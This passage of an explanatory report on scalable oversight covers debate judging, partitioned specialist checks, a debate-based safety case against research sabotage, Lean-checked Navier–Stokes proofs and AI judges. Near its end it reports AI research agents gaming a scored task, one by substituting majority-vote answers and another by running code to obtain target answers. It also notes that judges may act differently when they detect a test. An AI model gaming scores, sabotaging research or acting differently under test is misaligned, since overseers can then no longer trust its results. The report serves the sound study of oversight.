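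A judge with a positive score can still be unreliable. The judge in the first example favours the truth overall, but still thinks a lie is probably true after hearing the AI argue for it. Training on thousands of such verdicts could push a model towards honesty, but a hospital that relied on a single one could easily make a mistake.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, judged arguments from stronger models, some of which also had calculators. The table uses a version of the score that is based on squared errors and ranges from −2 to 2.

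| Procedure | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| The judge decides alone | 1.24 |
| The judge reads one argument for one side | 1.23 |
| The judge questions one adviser | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| The judge reads a debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate helped the judge most, but the gain was modest. The judge gave the right answer an average probability of about 81% without help and about 86% with the best form of debate. Questioning a single adviser was far worse than no help, apparently because conversation made the judge easier to mislead.

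The measure lets developers compare very different procedures on questions with known answers, but they have to assume that the ranking also holds for questions nobody can answer. The models that lied in this experiment were told to defend the wrong answer. A model with its own reasons to deceive might lie in other ways, or it might be honest on nearly every question and lie only when the stakes were high. For this reason, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at a procedure's worst scores as well as its average.

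### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no expert can answer a question, but each can check a small part of it. Suppose a patient's illness could belong to any of four medical specialities, and no doctor knows enough about all four to diagnose it. A cardiologist may still be able to rule out heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such partial judgments.

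For each patient, the tester picks one of the four specialists at random and asks whether the illness belongs to their field. A yes settles the question. A no rules out one answer, and the tester notes whether the AI had chosen it. If the AI was right, it can't have chosen the answer that the specialist ruled out. If it was wrong, it chose one of the three wrong answers, and the specialist ruled out one of those three at random, so the two match a third of the time. The AI's error rate is therefore three times the share of "no" cases in which it chose the ruled-out answer. In general, if there are K possible answers and the AI avoids the ruled-out one in a share q of these cases, its accuracy is

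A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

Suppose the tester asks about 400 patients and gets 100 yeses and 300 noes. If the AI chose the ruled-out answer for 30 of the 300, q is 0.9 and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. The 95% interval runs from about 60% to 80%. With a full diagnosis for each of those 300 patients, it would run from about 65% to 75%.

The yes answers also improve the estimate. If the AI was right about 72 of those 100 patients, weighting the two estimates by their precision gives 71%, with an interval from about 64% to 78%.

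Matching the precision of full answers takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many ruled-out answers. That is about 3.9 times as many in this example, but 71 times as many if there are 16 options and the AI is right only 20% of the time. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama had this problem when they asked a model to sort Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. On the smaller of their two sets of reports, ruled-out answers alone gave an accuracy estimate of 11%, with a standard error of about 16 points. The method worked much better on medical abstracts, where it gave an estimate of 68.8%, compared with 70.4% from full answers.

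In all these tests, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama generated the specialists' answers from existing answer keys, so their specialists never made mistakes, as real ones would. If specialists wrongly said no to a tenth of the illnesses in their own field, regardless of what the AI had answered, the estimate of 70% would fall to about 64%. If the specialists overlooked the same illnesses as the AI, their mistakes would instead make the AI look slightly better than it was.

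The method suits questions with a fixed list of answers that each belong to one field. For example, engineers could use it to find which part of a large system caused a failure. It fails when the right answer is missing from the list. If an illness belonged to none of the four specialities, every specialist would truthfully say no, and an AI that was wrong about every such patient would still score about 25%.

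### What a safety case needs from its judges

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why people can safely use a system for a particular purpose. Writing one out shows exactly where safety depends on people's judgement. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, drafted one for a future AI system that does research inside an AI company. The system works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours on a task that would take people a week or two, and then sends back a paper. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as false results. To prevent it, the developer trains the system through debates and continues this training while the system is in use. The argument rests on four claims:

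1. Training has taught the system to debate about as well as it can.
2. A system that debates that well gives correct answers most of the time.
3. Its error rate stays low in use, because training continues.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

The second claim depends on the human judges. A full debate would branch into a huge number of sub-arguments, so the debaters follow one branch until they reach a question small enough for a judge to settle. The developer would train a model to imitate human judges and use it to settle these questions. As in RLHF, random mistakes would average out, but systematic ones would teach the system to give wrong answers. The developer therefore has to show that the human judges' systematic errors stay below some limit, and that the model imitating them doesn't add too many of its own.

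Buhl and colleagues suggest holding trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where testers can compare the verdicts with known answers. They acknowledge that people who judge well in mathematics may judge badly elsewhere, and that it is hard to say how much systematic error would be too much. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, rhetorical tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points, which illustrates the kind of error that can occur.

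Even with good judges, the argument could fail. A debater might win with reasoning so complicated that neither side could find its flaw, and Buhl and colleagues rely on a newer form of debate to prevent this. Debaters might also avoid trying certain strong arguments in training so that training never rewarded those arguments, and nobody yet knows how to rule that out.

The fourth claim rests partly on arithmetic. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in a run, and training keeps the share of bad ones to 1%, or about ten. If effective sabotage takes 30 bad actions, the run is probably safe even if all ten serve the sabotage. The argument fails if sabotage takes only five.

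The safety case therefore covers only work in which serious harm would take many bad actions, and it excludes questions that depend on values. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is "not strong with current techniques." *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises research on such safety cases for focusing on justifying finished systems, while engineers in other industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The criticism applies less to Buhl and colleagues' draft, which was meant to find gaps in the research before anyone had built the system.

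### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, an overseer may not need to follow the argument. If someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check the proof even if it is too long for anyone to read. But the overseer still has to judge whether the formal statement of the theorem means what people think it means.

This mattered in 2026, when AI helped to produce two proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize problems concerns whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that some quantity, such as its speed, becomes infinite in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that this can happen if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that about ten thousand AI agents found the proof in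 88 hours, and that writing it in Lean and checking it took another 17. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof, written with extensive help from AI, that it can happen without any outside force. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the Lean code runs to about 230,000 lines for the first proof and 600,000 for the second. It adds that, at the time of writing, Buckmaster and Alpöge had not released the numerical part of their proof, so outsiders could not yet check all of it.

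The two proofs establish different results. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) explains that in OpenAI's proof, the fluid starts at rest and an outside force drives it to blow up. Without the force, it would stay at rest. The official description of the prize problem has four statements, labelled A to D, and C and D allow an outside force. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resolved the prize problem by establishing C and D, though it does not intend to claim the prize. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* points out that most people who talk about the Navier–Stokes problem mean the versions without a force. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't determine which version people should care about, and someone who heard only that a computer had confirmed "the Navier–Stokes proof" in September could easily have been mistaken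 about which theorem was confirmed.

The gap can be much wider. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) proposes a route to blowup without a force and comes with a Lean library that has no unproved steps. But the paper openly states that the library "contains no Navier-Stokes object". The library's theorems are about sequences and functions of time, and the fluid equations enter only through assumptions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a result in probability theory for which the Lean code covered only one special case.

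A formal proof can also differ from the written proof that comes with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT produced a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, but it had not checked the argument they supplied.

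Bastounis and colleagues also found two such mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. In one, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version needs five, so the Lean result is weaker. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. The mismatches don't affect the theorem that Lean checked, but they matter to anyone who wants to reuse a step from the paper, because Lean may have checked a different step.

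Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving ambiguity in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. If so, no program can guarantee a faithful translation every time, but people can still check a particular theorem. They need to read the formal statement and every definition it uses, and confirm that the proof adds no assumptions.

Planted errors can measure how well reviewers check formal statements. A tester could change one condition in a correct statement, for instance by allowing an outside force, and see which reviewers notice. The tester would have to understand the statement but not its proof, so the test would work even if no human could have found the proof.

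Machine-checked proof works for mathematics and for software whose requirements people can state precisely, but people still have to choose those requirements. For example, a program that rejects every scan report meets the requirement that it never accept a false one, but no proof can establish that a hospital should use it.

### AI judges

Most work has no formal proof, but developers can ask another AI to judge it. They should test that AI as they would a human judge, by measuring how often it catches problems and raises false alarms on cases with known verdicts, and by checking whether it makes the same mistakes as the system it judges. Shared mistakes are a serious concern because Shi and colleagues found that errors were more strongly correlated between two AI models than between a person and a model.

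*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how well AI models judge research. The models chose between two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would match at least 60% of 92 labels only about 4% of the time. But if ten models had all been guessing, the best of them would have reached 60% about one time in three, so the result is weak evidence that the best model had any skill.

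The labels are also imperfect. Suppose they are as accurate as the humans in the comparison, and that everyone's errors are independent. An agreement rate of 77% then means that the humans and the labels are each right about 87% of the time, so a perfect judge would match only about 87% of the labels. Under the same assumptions, the best model is right about 64% of the time.

Models are still far below that limit. Sarah Wang's November 2026 rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, found that two newer models scored near chance and one below it. With so few pairs, a fall from 60% to 50% could be luck. Still, the newer models are much stronger at mathematics and programming, and there is no sign that this made them better judges of research. A team that replaces its AI judge with a newer model should test it before relying on it, even if the newer model is better at everything else.

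Anthropic's experiment with AI researchers shows why judging matters. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. A method scored 0 if the strong model was no better than its teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would have if trained on the correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five further days, but their best method gave no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model.

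Some of the copies also cheated. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose that, ignoring the teacher. On a programming task, another ran the code to get the answers it was supposed to predict. Anthropic's staff understood the tasks and had a score based on known answers, so they were able to catch and disqualify these entries. Anthropic expects that evaluating research, rather than coming up with ideas, could become the main bottleneck. An AI judge would be most valuable where people can't recognise such tricks themselves, but that is also where they would find it hardest to tell whether the judge had missed one.

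AI judges are easier to test than people. A realistic test with rare planted faults could take an ethics board decades, but a developer could run an AI judge through thousands of cases in a day and repeat the test after every update. The developer should include persuasive wrong answers from the system the judge will oversee, and sound answers that look suspicious. The judge may still behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.
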